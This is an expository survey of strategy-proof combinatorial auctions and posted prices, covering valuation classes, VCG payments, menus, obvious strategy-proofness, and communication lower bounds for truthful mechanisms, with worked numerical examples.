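# Strategy-proof combinatorial allocation and posted prices: what can be achieved, what can be computed, and what is used

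## Packages, private values and strategy-proof rules

A combinatorial auction sells several different items at once and lets bidders put values on packages as well as on single items. Economists have proposed such auctions for radio spectrum licences, pollution permits and airport landing slots, where the value of one item often depends on which others the bidder gets. Universities face a closely related problem when they allocate course seats to students, usually without money.

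Only the bidders know what the packages are worth to them, and under many rules a bidder does better by misstating those values. If winners pay what they bid, a bidder who bids the full value gains nothing by winning, so everybody bids below their true value and has to guess how far below. Under a strategy-proof rule, no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, so bidders don't need to guess. The best-known rule of this kind collects full reports of bidders' values and computes prices from them. A much simpler one posts prices in advance and lets buyers take what they like. Researchers study how much of the value at stake such rules can secure, and how much communication, computing and human effort they require.

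### The problem

*Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron, 2023) sets out the standard model, in which a seller has m items to allocate among n bidders. Bidder i has a private valuation vᵢ, which assigns a number to each of the 2ᵐ possible packages. The empty package is worth nothing, and adding an item never lowers a package's value. If bidder i receives package S and pays p, their utility is vᵢ(S) − p. An allocation gives the bidders non-overlapping packages, and its welfare is the sum of the bidders' values for the packages they receive. Payments do not count towards welfare because they only move money from bidders to the seller.

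A rule has an approximation ratio of c if it secures at least 1/c of the highest possible welfare for every combination of valuations in the class under study. A ratio of 1 is optimal, and a ratio of 2 guarantees half of the highest possible welfare. For rules that use random draws, the guarantee applies to average welfare over the draws.

The number of packages is the first obstacle. A valuation consists of more than a million numbers with 20 items and more than a billion with 30. That is too many for a bidder to list in practice, so most of the theory assumes that valuations have some structure.

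### Classes of valuations

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) illustrates the two ways in which a package's value can differ from the sum of its items' values. A diner might offer $40 for a steak dish and a fine bottle of wine together but only $10 for either alone, so the two are complements. A shopper might offer $10 for either a blue shirt or a red one and still only $10 for both, so the shirts are substitutes.

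The table defines the classes that recur in the literature. Each example gives a bidder's values for item A, item B and the pair, in that order.

| Class | Condition | Two-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A package is worth the sum of its items | 3, 4, 7 |
| Unit-demand | A package is worth as much as its best single item | 3, 4, 4 |
| Single-minded | Only one particular package (or anything containing it) has value | 0, 0, 10 |
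| Gross substitutes | A higher price on one item never reduces demand for another | 3, 4, 6: at prices of 1 and 1 the bidder buys both, and keeps B if A's price rises to 3 |
| Submodular | An item adds less value the more the bidder already holds | 3, 4, 6: B adds 4 on its own and 3 after A |
| XOS | The value is the highest total among several additive price lists | 3, 4, 6: the lists (3, 3) and (2, 4) |
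| Subadditive | Two packages together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values | 3, 4, 6: the pair's 6 is below 3 + 4 |

The last four rows share one example because those four classes are the same when there are only two items. With three items, they differ. Lehmann and colleagues proved that each class in the order gross substitutes, submodular, XOS, subadditive lies strictly inside the next, and their examples separating the classes are small enough to check by hand.

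A bidder who adds up item values of 2, 2 and 4 but never values any package above 4 has a submodular valuation that violates gross substitutes. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, the bidder's best purchase is the first two items. If the price of the first item rises to 2, the best purchase becomes the third item alone, so the bidder no longer demands the second item even though its price has not changed. A bidder who values any one or two of three items at 2, and all three at 3, is XOS but not submodular, since the second item adds nothing and the third adds 1. A bidder who values single items at 2, pairs at 3 and the full set at 5 is subadditive but not XOS, because any additive list that reaches 5 on three items gives more than 3 to some pair. This last valuation seems to have no complements, but once the bidder owns one item, either of the others adds only 1, while the two together add 3.

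Additive and unit-demand valuations both satisfy gross substitutes, so they are at the bottom of this hierarchy. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014) gives the same order, starting with additive valuations. The valuations of single-minded bidders who want two or more items are outside the hierarchy, because those items are complements.

Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that when all bidders have valuations in the innermost class, gross substitutes, there are prices for individual items at which every bidder can get their favourite package at the same time. The resulting allocation has the highest possible welfare. Gul and Stacchetti later showed that for any valuation outside the class, there are bidders inside it with whom such prices do not exist. Lehmann and colleagues showed that with three or more items, gross substitutes valuations have zero volume in the space of all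 valuations, while submodular ones have positive volume. A positive result about gross substitutes therefore covers a narrow case, but an impossibility result is very strong because it holds even for this small class.

### The VCG mechanism

For a single item, William Vickrey's 1961 second-price auction gives bidders no reason to misreport their values. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the winner's own bid does not affect the price. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the idea to packages. It picks the allocation with the highest reported welfare and charges each winner the loss their presence causes the others.

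Suppose items A and B are for sale. Bidder X values the pair at 10 and either item alone at nothing. Y values A at 6 and has no use for B, and Z values B at 7 and has no use for A. Giving A to Y and B to Z yields a welfare of 13, against 10 if X gets the pair, so Y and Z win. Without Y, the highest possible welfare for the other bidders is 10, with the pair going to X. With Y, their welfare is 7, all of it Z's. Y therefore pays 10 − 7 = 3. By the same calculation, Z pays 10 − 6 = 4. Y and Z each gain 3, and X pays nothing.

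Y cannot do better by lying. Any report above 3 wins A, because together with Z's 7 it beats X's 10, and the price is 3 whether Y reports 4 or 100. If Y reports less than 3, X wins the pair and Y forgoes a gain of 3. Exaggerating can hurt Y when the true value is low. If A were worth only 2 to Y, a report of 5 would win it at a price of 3, for a loss of 1. X could win only by reporting more than 13 for the pair, and would then pay 13 for something worth 10.

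Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives the general proof. Bidder i pays the welfare that the others could reach without i, minus the value they get in the chosen allocation. Nothing i reports can change the first amount. The second amount is a credit to i, and adding it to i's own value gives total welfare. Bidder i therefore wants to maximise total welfare, which the mechanism does when i reports truthfully. The argument depends on an exact maximum. If the seller's algorithm finds a good but not optimal allocation, a bidder may be able to steer it to a better one with a false report.

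Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, prove a version of a theorem by Holmström. Under weak assumptions about which valuations are possible, VCG is the only rule based on direct reports that is strategy-proof, is always efficient and charges losers nothing. A strategy-proof rule that charges losers nothing but departs from VCG prices must therefore sometimes lose welfare. However, VCG revenue can be low. In the example, the seller collects 7 although X offered 10 for the same two items. Ausubel and Milgrom regard such low revenue as decisive against VCG in most practical settings.

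### Truthfulness as choice from a menu

VCG looks complicated from the seller's side. From a single bidder's side it is a price list. The price of package S for bidder i is the best welfare the others could get from all the items, minus the best they could get from the items left over once S is gone. These are the prices in the example:

| Bidder | Price of A | Price of B | Price of the pair | Best choice |
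|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 7 | 13 | Nothing |
| Y | 3 | 10 | 10 | A |
| Z | 10 | 4 | 10 | B |

Each row depends only on what the other two bidders reported, and each bidder receives their favourite entry.

Nisan proves that a rule is strategy-proof if and only if, with the others' reports held fixed, the bidder faces a fixed price for each available outcome and gets their favourite at those prices. These conditions are sufficient because a bidder who already gets the best entry on a price list they cannot change gains nothing by misreporting. They are also necessary, because if two reports gave the bidder the same package at different prices, the bidder would always make the cheaper report. Likewise, if another report led to a package the bidder preferred at its price, the bidder would make that report instead. Dobzinski (2016), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*,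 calls this result the taxation principle and the price list a menu.

Every strategy-proof rule gives each participant a menu, but the rule's description may not make that menu easy to see. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) studies rules that match applicants to institutions without money. It proposes describing such a rule to each participant in two steps, first how the others' reports determine the participant's menu, then how the participant's own report picks their favourite from it. The usual description of a serial dictatorship, where applicants choose in turn from the places still open, already has this form, but that of deferred acceptance, an algorithm widely used in school admissions, does not. The paper gives a menu description of deferred acceptance and proves that no small change to the usual description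 contains one. Two descriptions of the same rule can therefore differ greatly in how clearly they show that participants cannot gain by misreporting.

Posted prices are the simplest case. The seller fixes the prices before hearing from any buyer, and buyers arrive one after another and take the package they like best from what is left. Suppose the seller in the example asks 5 for A and 6 for B. The pair costs 11, so X declines, Y buys A and Z buys B in any order of arrival, and welfare is 13. At 4 for each item, the order matters. If X comes first, X takes the pair for 8 and welfare is 10, so the optimum is 1.3 times as high. At 7 for A and 8 for B, nothing sells. Buyers have no reason to misrepresent their values under posted prices, so the difficulty is choosing prices without knowing those values. There are now strong guarantees for this problem when the seller knows the distributions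 that the values come from.

Such a seller also needs each buyer to answer only one question: "Which package would you buy at these prices?" Computer scientists call this a demand query. A value query is the more basic question of what one named package is worth to the buyer.

### Degrees of truthfulness

In a rule where everyone submits one sealed report, strategy-proofness is a single family of inequalities. Write f for the package bidder i receives, p for the payment, and v₋ᵢ for the reports of the others. Then for every true valuation vᵢ, every lie vᵢ′ and every v₋ᵢ,

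vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − p(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − p(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ).

Game theorists say that truth-telling is a dominant strategy, and "dominant-strategy incentive-compatible", or DSIC, means the same thing.

In auctions with several rounds, bidders can react to one another, and this can make it profitable to lie. Suppose Alice announces her bid before Bob bids in a second-price auction for one item. If Bob will bid his own value regardless, Alice can do no better than bid hers. But Bob might plan to bid 9 if Alice bids 10, and 0 if she bids 8. If Alice's value is 10, she then gains 1 by bidding truthfully and 10 by bidding 8. No valuation would lead Bob to behave this way, but the rules allow it. The auction is therefore not strategy-proof, but it is ex-post truthful, which means that honesty is best for each bidder provided the others play according to some possible valuation.

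Much of the computer science literature, including Dobzinski's paper, uses "truthful" for the ex-post notion, so its difference from strategy-proofness is easy to overlook. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, distinguishes the two, and the difference matters a great deal for how much communication is needed. Nisan shows that any ex-post truthful mechanism becomes strategy-proof if the seller removes every action that no valuation would call for. But this may require asking for complete reports up front, which could be far too long.

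Randomized mechanisms can be truthful in two senses. A universally truthful mechanism is a random draw among mechanisms that are each truthful. For example, the seller might toss a coin, then sell all the items as a single lot by second-price auction if it lands heads and post prices if it lands tails. Even a bidder who knew the result of the toss would have no reason to lie. A weaker condition, truthfulness in expectation, requires only that honesty gives the highest average utility over the draws. This is enough for bidders who care only about average utility and don't know the result of the draw when they bid, but risk-averse bidders may still gain by lying.

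All of these definitions assume that bidders can work out that honesty is best. Li (2015), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, asked when this is easy, starting with a comparison of two auctions. In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Choosing when to drop out amounts to choosing a bid, so standard theory predicts the same result in both. In laboratory experiments, however, people follow the dominant strategy noticeably more often in the ascending auction.

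Li's explanation compares the reasoning a bidder needs at the moment of decision in each auction. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10 and wonders whether to bid $11 in the sealed auction. A bid of $11 might win at a price well below $10, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $10 is at least as good, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid and notice that whenever $11 wins at a price below $10, $10 wins at that price too. The ascending auction requires no such reasoning. When the price is $7, dropping out gives a payoff of zero for certain, while staying in and leaving at $10 never gives less than zero. Once the price has passed $10, staying in can't give more than zero, which is what leaving gives.

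A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, or OSP, if every bidder has a truthful strategy Sᵢ such that, for each alternative strategy Sᵢ′ and each point at which the two first call for different actions,

sup uᵢ(h, Sᵢ′, S₋ᵢ) ≤ inf uᵢ(h, Sᵢ, S₋ᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the bidder's utility, h is any course of play so far that the bidder cannot rule out, and S₋ᵢ is any behaviour of the others from then on. The left side is the highest utility the bidder could get by deviating, and the right side is the lowest they could get by being honest. The condition is much stronger than strategy-proofness because the two sides may assume different behaviour by the other bidders. Strategy-proofness compares truth and lie against the same reports by others, while OSP compares every outcome of the truth with every outcome of the lie (Golowich and Li 2022, *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof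 Mechanisms*).

Li proved that obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanisms are exactly those in which a bidder who cannot reason case by case can still recognise honesty as dominant. Such a bidder cannot tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, because in both they either win and pay at most their bid or lose and pay nothing. Bidding above one's value can be profitable in the third-price auction, so they cannot recognise honesty as dominant in the second-price auction. Li also showed that OSP rules are the ones a seller can carry out when each bidder can check only their own dealings with the seller.

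Posted prices are obviously strategy-proof (OSP) because a buyer sees the prices before choosing. A bidder in a sealed second-price auction also faces a menu, either the item at the highest rival bid or nothing, but has to bid before seeing it. Whether a rule is OSP therefore depends on the order of moves as well as on who gets what at which price.

### Four separate limits

VCG is strategy-proof and maximizes welfare, so the difficulty of achieving high welfare comes from the other requirements a usable rule must meet.

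Bidders can exchange only a limited number of bits. Qiu notes that maximising welfare, and therefore running VCG, requires communication exponential in m for general, subadditive, XOS and submodular valuations. Gross substitutes valuations are the only exception. Such bounds hold even if every party has unlimited computing power, because they count the private information that the parties must exchange.

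Computing time can be a barrier even when communication is not. A bidder whose value for a package is the sum of its item values, up to a fixed cap, can describe the whole valuation in m + 1 numbers. However, Lehmann and colleagues showed that finding the best allocation among such bidders is NP-hard. They also gave a fast greedy algorithm that guarantees at least half the optimal welfare for all submodular bidders, but VCG needs the exact optimum.

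A strategy-proof rule that is easy to compute may still fail if participants do not see that honesty is best. Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) is the most developed formal standard of simplicity, though it leaves out other possible sources of confusion, such as having too many packages to compare.

Finding a rule can be intractable even when the rule is easy to run, because a designer who wants the highest revenue, or the best rule of a simple kind, has to search a vast space. Golowich and Li studied a narrower task, in which the designer already knows which outcomes to bring about and wants to know whether honest play can support them. For strategy-proofness, the designer only needs to check a list of inequalities. For OSP, there are exponentially many possible sequences of questions, but Golowich and Li found an algorithm that gives the answer without trying them all. The two checks are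 similarly hard. Both are quick when the designer writes the rule out as a full table of payoffs, and both are probably intractable in the worst case when a compact logical circuit describes the rule instead.

Three labels describe this kind of difficulty. All concern whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays within a fixed power of the input size.

- NP-hard: at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.
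- #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"): at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any such problem, where finding one may already be difficult.
- PSPACE-hard: at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, such as working out who wins a long two-player game under perfect play.

Most researchers believe that no problem with any of these labels has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. The labels describe how difficulty grows with problem size in the worst case, so an auction with a few items can be easy to solve even when the general problem is PSPACE-hard.

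## Lower-bound proofs: truthful auctions with limited communication

Complete reports of bidders' values quickly become too long to send, so a workable auction must use far less information. Theorists usually allow polynomial communication, meaning the total number of bits stays within a fixed power of the numbers of items and bidders. This limit reduces welfare somewhat even when everyone is honest. Whether welfare must fall much further when bidders also need a reason to be honest is a central open problem, and the proofs so far cover only special cases. In this section, "truthful" means ex-post truthful. Every strategy-proof mechanism is ex-post truthful, so a limit on truthful mechanisms also applies to strategy-proof ones.

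### The benchmark with honest bidders

*Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) sets out what polynomial communication can achieve with and without incentives. The table gives approximation ratios, and "order" means up to constant factors.

| Valuations | Best possible ratio if bidders are honest | Best known deterministic truthful mechanism |
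|---|---|---|
| General | order √m | order m/log m |
| Subadditive | 2 | order √(m/log m) |
| XOS | e/(e−1), about 1.58 | order √(m/log m) |
| Submodular | between about 1.23 and 1.58 | order √(m/log m) |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1, by running VCG |

With 1,000 items, √m is about 32, m/log m about 100 and √(m/log m) about 10 (logarithms to base 2). The gap is largest in the middle rows, where at most half the welfare is lost when bidders are honest, but the guarantee of the best truthful rule gets worse without limit as items are added. Randomised rules do far better in these rows. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives a posted-price mechanism with a ratio of order log log m for XOS bidders.

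### Why VCG prices fail on an approximate allocation

Combining a good approximation algorithm with VCG prices is the obvious way to close the gap, but it may not give a truthful auction. For example, bidders can sometimes gain by lying when VCG prices are used with the greedy rule for single-minded bidders that Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham published in 2002. Under this rule, the seller divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in the package, ranks the bids by this score, and goes down the list accepting every bid whose items are all still free.

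Suppose items a, b, c and d are for sale. One bidder offers 11 for all four, a second offers 6 for item a, and a third offers 4 for item b. Their scores are 11/√4 = 5.5, 6 and 4. The second bidder gets a, the first loses because a is already taken, and the third gets b. Welfare is 10, while the optimum is 11.

If the second bidder is charged a VCG price, they pay the welfare the others would have without them minus the welfare the others have with them. Without the second bidder, the greedy rule would give all four items to the first, for a welfare of 11, and the others' welfare is otherwise 4. The price is therefore 11 − 4 = 7 for an item worth 6, so the second bidder loses 1 by reporting honestly. Had they reported 5, the first bidder would have ranked highest, and the second would have won nothing and paid nothing.

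The paper corrects the prices and keeps the allocation. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The second bidder needs a score of at least 5.5 to stay ahead of the first, so they pay 5.5. The third bidder pays 0, because once item a is sold nobody else can take b. A winner's own bid doesn't affect their price, and bidders win exactly when their value is above that price. Asking for a larger package lowers the score and raises the price, while a smaller package is worth nothing to a single-minded bidder.

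The rule has a ratio of √m. To prove this, we assign each package in the best allocation to the accepted bid that blocked it, or to itself if it won. If a package T is assigned to an accepted bid for package S with value v(S), T had no higher score, so its value is at most v(S)·√|T|/√|S|. The packages assigned to S don't overlap and each contains an item of S, so there are at most |S| of them, and together they contain at most m items. The sum of the square roots of their sizes is largest when they are all the same size, and is then at most √(|S|·m). Their total value is therefore at most √m·v(S). Summing over all accepted bids shows that the best allocation is worth at most √m times the total value of the accepted bids.

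Single-minded bidders can describe their whole valuation briefly, so the greedy rule saves computing time more than communication. Its truthfulness also depends on each bidder wanting only one particular package. Suppose X values a at 6 and b at 5 but has no use for both, and Y offers 5.5 for a. The greedy rule gives a to X at a price of 5.5, for a gain of 0.5. If X bids only for b, Y gets a, and X gets b for free and gains 5.

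### Exact optimisation over a restricted set

The other repair keeps VCG prices and changes the allocation rule. The VCG proof requires an exact maximum, but the maximum can be over any set of allocations that the seller fixes before the auction. A maximal-in-range mechanism, also called VCG-based, finds the best allocation in such a set and charges VCG prices calculated over the same set. This takes n + 1 searches, one with all the bidders and one without each bidder in turn.

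The shortest useful list contains only the allocations that give everything to one bidder, which makes the mechanism a second-price auction for a single lot. Its approximation ratio is at most m, because at most m bidders win anything in the best allocation and the single winner values the full set at least as much as any of them values their share. Longer lists allow better allocations but require more communication.

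An earlier mechanism, by Holzman and colleagues, split the items into γ chunks of equal size and kept each chunk whole. A bidder then has only 2^γ packages to value, and the ratio is of order m/√γ. Qiu and Weinberg improve this to m/γ with 2^(order γ) bits of communication by using many different partitions. Assigning items to γ chunks at random puts any given γ items in different chunks with probability γ!/γ^γ. This is only exponentially small in γ, so a list of 2^(order γ) partitions can include, for every set of γ items, one that separates them. The same holds for 4γ items with somewhat more partitions, so the mechanism can divide any 4γ items in every possible way.

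This is enough to guarantee the ratio. In the best allocation, fewer than m/2γ bidders receive more than 2γ items each. Giving all the items to one of these bidders gives at least 2γ/m of their combined value. The other winners fit into at most m/2γ groups, each holding at most 4γ items in total. The mechanism can serve any one group exactly as the best allocation does, and serving the most valuable group gives at least 2γ/m of the other winners' combined value. The better of the two options is worth at least γ/m of the optimum. With polynomial communication, γ is of order log m, which gives the m/log m in the table.

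No maximal-in-range mechanism can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Qiu and Weinberg's proof splits the items at random into packages of γ/2 items and gives each package to a different single-minded bidder. The optimum serves all 2m/γ bidders, so a mechanism with a ratio of m/γ must always serve at least two. There are fewer than m² pairs of bidders, so the mechanism must serve some pair together in at least 1/m² of the possible splits. Its list must then contain so many allocations that it "shatters" some set of order γ items, meaning that it includes every way of dividing them between those two bidders. Finding the best allocation on the list therefore requires solving the full two-bidder problem on those items, which takes 2^(order γ) bits.

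Without complements, the seller can get within a factor of 2√m of the best allocation by choosing the better of two options, giving everything to one bidder or giving each bidder at most one item. In the best allocation, at most √m bidders receive √m or more items, so giving everything to one of them secures at least 1/√m of this group's value. Every other bidder receives fewer than √m items, and by subadditivity one of those items is worth at least 1/√m of the bidder's package. For almost twenty years nobody improved on this order with a deterministic truthful mechanism. Qiu and Weinberg reached √(m/γ) by sorting the items into √(m/γ) buckets, letting each bidder buy from only one bucket, and applying the chunk method inside each. They also proved a lower bound of order √m/log m for all maximal-in-range mechanisms with polynomial communication, even when every bidder is submodular, which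 leaves a gap of √(log m) for this family. *Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension* (Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf, 2014) gave the best previous lower bound, about m^(1/3).

The VCG family is wide but doesn't include every truthful mechanism. Daniely and colleagues proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism for single-minded bidders achieves a ratio of m^(1−ε) for any constant ε > 0. The greedy rule achieves √m, so it lies outside the family. Posted-price mechanisms also lie outside it.

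### Limits on value queries and on computing time

Stronger results about all truthful mechanisms are known in two models that restrict the seller more. In the value-query model, the seller can only ask bidders how much they value particular bundles. In the computational model, each bidder submits a compact description of their valuation, such as a small circuit, and the mechanism must run in polynomial time.

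Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer first used the shattering argument in the computational model, for combinatorial public projects, where a single set of projects serves everyone. *VC v. VCG* (Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2009) extended it to auctions with VCG-based mechanisms, mainly for two bidders. If the items are divided between the two bidders at random, any fixed allocation agrees with the division on about half of them. A list of allocations must therefore be exponentially long if, for every division, it contains one that agrees on noticeably more than half the items. Such a list shatters a set of m^α of the m items, for some constant α > 0, and the mechanism has to solve an NP-hard problem exactly on that set. The conclusion assumes that not all problems in NP have polynomial-size circuits.

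In a 2011 paper on submodular bidders and value queries, Dobzinski extended the lower bounds beyond VCG by analysing the menus that mechanisms offer. He proved that any truthful mechanism with a good ratio must sometimes offer a bidder a menu with exponentially many attractive packages. The mechanism has to give the bidder their favourite, and value queries can't find it without trying a vast number of packages. A deterministic truthful mechanism therefore can't achieve a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) without that many queries, whereas 1.58 is achievable in the same model if bidders are honest. In the same year, Dughmi and Vondrák proved for the same setting that even randomised mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation have a ratio that grows as some power of m.

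Dobzinski and Vondrák later proved the bound of about √m for submodular bidders in the computational model as well. For general valuations, Daniely and colleagues constructed a class of compactly described valuations for which an algorithm achieves a ratio of m^ε if bidders are honest, but no truthful polynomial-time mechanism can achieve m^(1−ε) unless NP problems have polynomial-size circuits. Qiu and Weinberg sharpened the truthful bound to order m/log m, assuming that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true. Their reduction encodes the formula in one bidder's valuation so that the bidder's favourite menu entry gives a solution, which means that a truthful mechanism has to solve the formula to find that entry.

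Neither model lets buyers choose their preferred package from a price list, which real bidders may be able to do. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020), in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, point out that answering such a demand query is NP-hard even for submodular valuations. The computational model therefore rules out posted prices, since it assumes that a buyer could not work out what to buy. If buyers can answer demand queries, randomised posted-price mechanisms have much better ratios than these lower bounds allow. Communication bounds avoid this difficulty because a buyer needs only m bits to name a package, however hard it was to choose.

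### Few bits imply few menus

A long menu is no obstacle in the communication model, because a bidder can read it privately and name their favourite option. Dobzinski therefore counted how many different menus a bidder might face as the others' valuations vary. The logarithm of this number, called the taxation complexity, is the number of bits needed to specify the bidder's menu. For general and subadditive valuations, the taxation complexity of a truthful mechanism is at most its communication. For XOS valuations it is larger by at most a factor of about m, and for submodular valuations the factor also includes the number of different prices on the menus.

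The main idea is clearest when every package has a finite price. Suppose the mechanism uses C bits, and add a final bit in which bidder i reports whether they made a positive profit. For each menu M that bidder i could face, let the "copy" of M be a bidder whose value for every package equals its price on M. When the copy of M faces M, no package yields a profit, so the last bit is 0.

Suppose that, for two different menus M and M′, the conversation is the same when the copy of M faces M as when the copy of M′ faces M′. Each party's messages depend only on their own valuation and the conversation so far, so swapping the two copies would leave the conversation unchanged. But the menus differ on some package, which, say, costs more on M than on M′. The copy of M, now facing M′, can buy that package for less than they value it, so the last bit changes to 1, which is a contradiction. Every menu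 therefore has its own conversation. With C + 1 bits there are at most 2^(C+1) conversations, and so at most 2^(C+1) menus.

The proof fails if the class under study does not contain the valuations that the copies need, and gross substitutes is the exceptional class where this happens. In a two-bidder VCG auction, bidder 2's prices depend only on bidder 1's valuation, and different valuations produce different menus. The number of gross substitutes valuations is doubly exponential in m, so specifying the menu takes exponentially many bits, although running the auction takes only polynomially many.

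Dobzinski showed that if a truthful mechanism for two bidders uses polynomial communication, there is also a simultaneous protocol with the same ratio and polynomial communication. In such a protocol, each bidder sends one message without seeing the other's, and the seller allocates the items with no further communication. Taking turns can reduce communication exponentially in general, but not for two bidders in a truthful auction. To prove a lower bound for truthful two-bidder auctions, it is therefore enough to find a problem that is hard for simultaneous protocols.

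### Two bidders with XOS valuations

Assadi and colleagues found such a problem and proved the first gap between truthful and honest communication. Two honest XOS bidders can reach a ratio of 4/3, about 1.333. A deterministic truthful mechanism cannot do better than 240/179, about 1.341, unless its communication is exponential in m. The same bound applies to universally truthful mechanisms that beat 240/179 with probability noticeably above one half.

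They start from a construction by Braverman, Mao and Weinberg. Each bidder has an exponentially long list of sets, each containing half of the items. A package is worth the largest number of items that it shares with any set on the list. The lists are built from two further sets, S and T, also of size m/2. S and T share m/3 items, although two random sets of this size would share only m/4. Alice knows S and Bob knows T. Alice's list consists of random sets that share m/3 items with S, and Bob's of random sets that share m/3 with T.

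Because of these biases, a set of Alice's and a set of Bob's typically share 7m/27 items. Together they cover only 20m/27 items, or about 0.74m, so the two bidders can't reach a welfare of 0.75m. The construction then adds one special set to each list. The two special sets don't overlap, so together they give a welfare of m. They also share m/3 items with S and T, so neither bidder can recognise their own. The bidders could identify the special sets if they first told each other S and T, but if both have to speak at once, even finding out whether the special sets exist takes exponentially many bits.

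However, a seller doesn't need to know this to allocate the items well. If Alice gets a random set from her list, worth m/2 to her, about half of Bob's special set remains, worth m/4 to him, for a total of 3m/4. Assadi and colleagues therefore placed two such constructions on the same items and put special sets in only one of them. They also correlated the constructions so that Alice's sets from one and Bob's sets from the other overlap more than random sets would, because otherwise a mixed allocation could reach 3m/4. Any allocation that gets more than 3/4 − 1/240 of the optimum then reveals which construction contains the special sets, and short simultaneous messages can't convey that.

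The gap is only about half a percent, and the proof doesn't extend to more than two bidders. With three XOS bidders, protocols that assume honest bidders can't achieve an approximation ratio better than 27/19 (about 1.42), which is already worse than the two-bidder bound for truthful protocols.

### Three bidders, and why the gap closes again

*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) finds a larger gap with three bidders, each either subadditive or single-minded. Honest bidders can reach a ratio of 2, but a deterministic truthful mechanism needs exponential communication to do better than 1 + √3, about 2.73.

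The hard case has two subadditive bidders, who could get a welfare of c together, and one single-minded bidder, who wants a package S. The single-minded bidder's menu offers S at a price p that depends only on the other two bidders. This price can be wrong in two ways. The single-minded bidder may value S at just over p and buy it when the remaining items are almost worthless to the other two, so that welfare is about p although c was possible. Or the single-minded bidder may value S at just under p and decline it when the other two could get c from the items outside S. The optimum is then about c + p, but the mechanism gets only c/2, because finding more than half of the best welfare for two subadditive bidders takes exponential communication.

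Let x = p/c. The ratio is 1/x in the first case and 2(1 + x) in the second. Raising the price lowers the first ratio and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives 2x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366, and the ratio is 1/x = 1 + √3.

If everyone knew which package S the single-minded bidder wanted, the other two could easily say whether the remaining items were worth anything to them. The full proof therefore needs uncertainty about S. It shows that a menu with good enough prices for the possible packages takes exponentially many bits to learn, so by Dobzinski's results the auction also needs exponential communication. Because this argument uses the menu directly instead of simultaneous protocols, it isn't restricted to two bidders. Ron and colleagues also proved that when two bidders are each XOS or single-minded, no truthful mechanism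 with polynomial communication can achieve an approximation ratio better than about 1.62, while 4/3 is possible if the bidders are honest.

An honest protocol for three bidders can try every set of single-minded winners and, for each set, run a known 2-approximation for the subadditive bidders on the remaining items. Communication stays polynomial with up to O(log m) bidders, so the gap persists up to that number.

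With many more bidders, the 1 + √3 limit on truthful mechanisms no longer separates them from honest protocols. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, proved that honest protocols for subadditive and single-minded bidders then cannot do better than a 3-approximation, which is a weaker guarantee than 1 + √3. An honest protocol can achieve 3 by finding the best allocation to the single-minded bidders alone and a 2-approximation for the subadditive bidders alone, then using whichever is worth more.

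Surprisingly, bidders who can state their whole valuation in a short message make the problem harder. For example, adding many single-minded bidders to XOS bidders raises the limit from 1.58 to 2. Suppose the items are arranged in a grid. Each XOS bidder has a row and a long private list of small groups of columns they would like, while each single-minded bidder wants one full column. If all the XOS bidders share a group of columns, the seller can give them those columns and sell almost all the others whole to the single-minded bidders, for a welfare close to 2. Finding the shared group takes exponential communication, and without it the seller can satisfy only one side, for a welfare of about 1. With subadditive bidders, dividing the items within each column is also hard, which raises the limit to 3.

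### General valuations

For general valuations, no one has yet proved that deterministic truthful mechanisms must do worse than protocols that assume honest bidders. Qiu stated in October 2026 that no non-trivial lower bound covers all such mechanisms. The only limit known to apply to all of them is √m, which also holds for honest bidders, while the best known mechanism has a ratio of order m/log m. Randomised truthful mechanisms already match √m, as Ron and colleagues note, so the question concerns only deterministic ones. Assadi and colleagues write that VCG-based mechanisms also match √m, but Qiu and Weinberg's lower bound shows that deterministic VCG-based mechanisms cannot.

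Many researchers suspect that maximal-in-range mechanisms are the best deterministic ones. No deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication has beaten the best maximal-in-range mechanism of its time for general, subadditive, XOS or submodular valuations, the four standard classes without an exact solution. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan proved that every deterministic truthful mechanism with four natural properties maximises a weighted and adjusted form of welfare over a fixed list, and Qiu and Weinberg show that such mechanisms have no better guarantees than maximal-in-range ones. But truthful mechanisms without those properties exist, and some are so strange that Ron and colleagues doubt anyone can classify them all.

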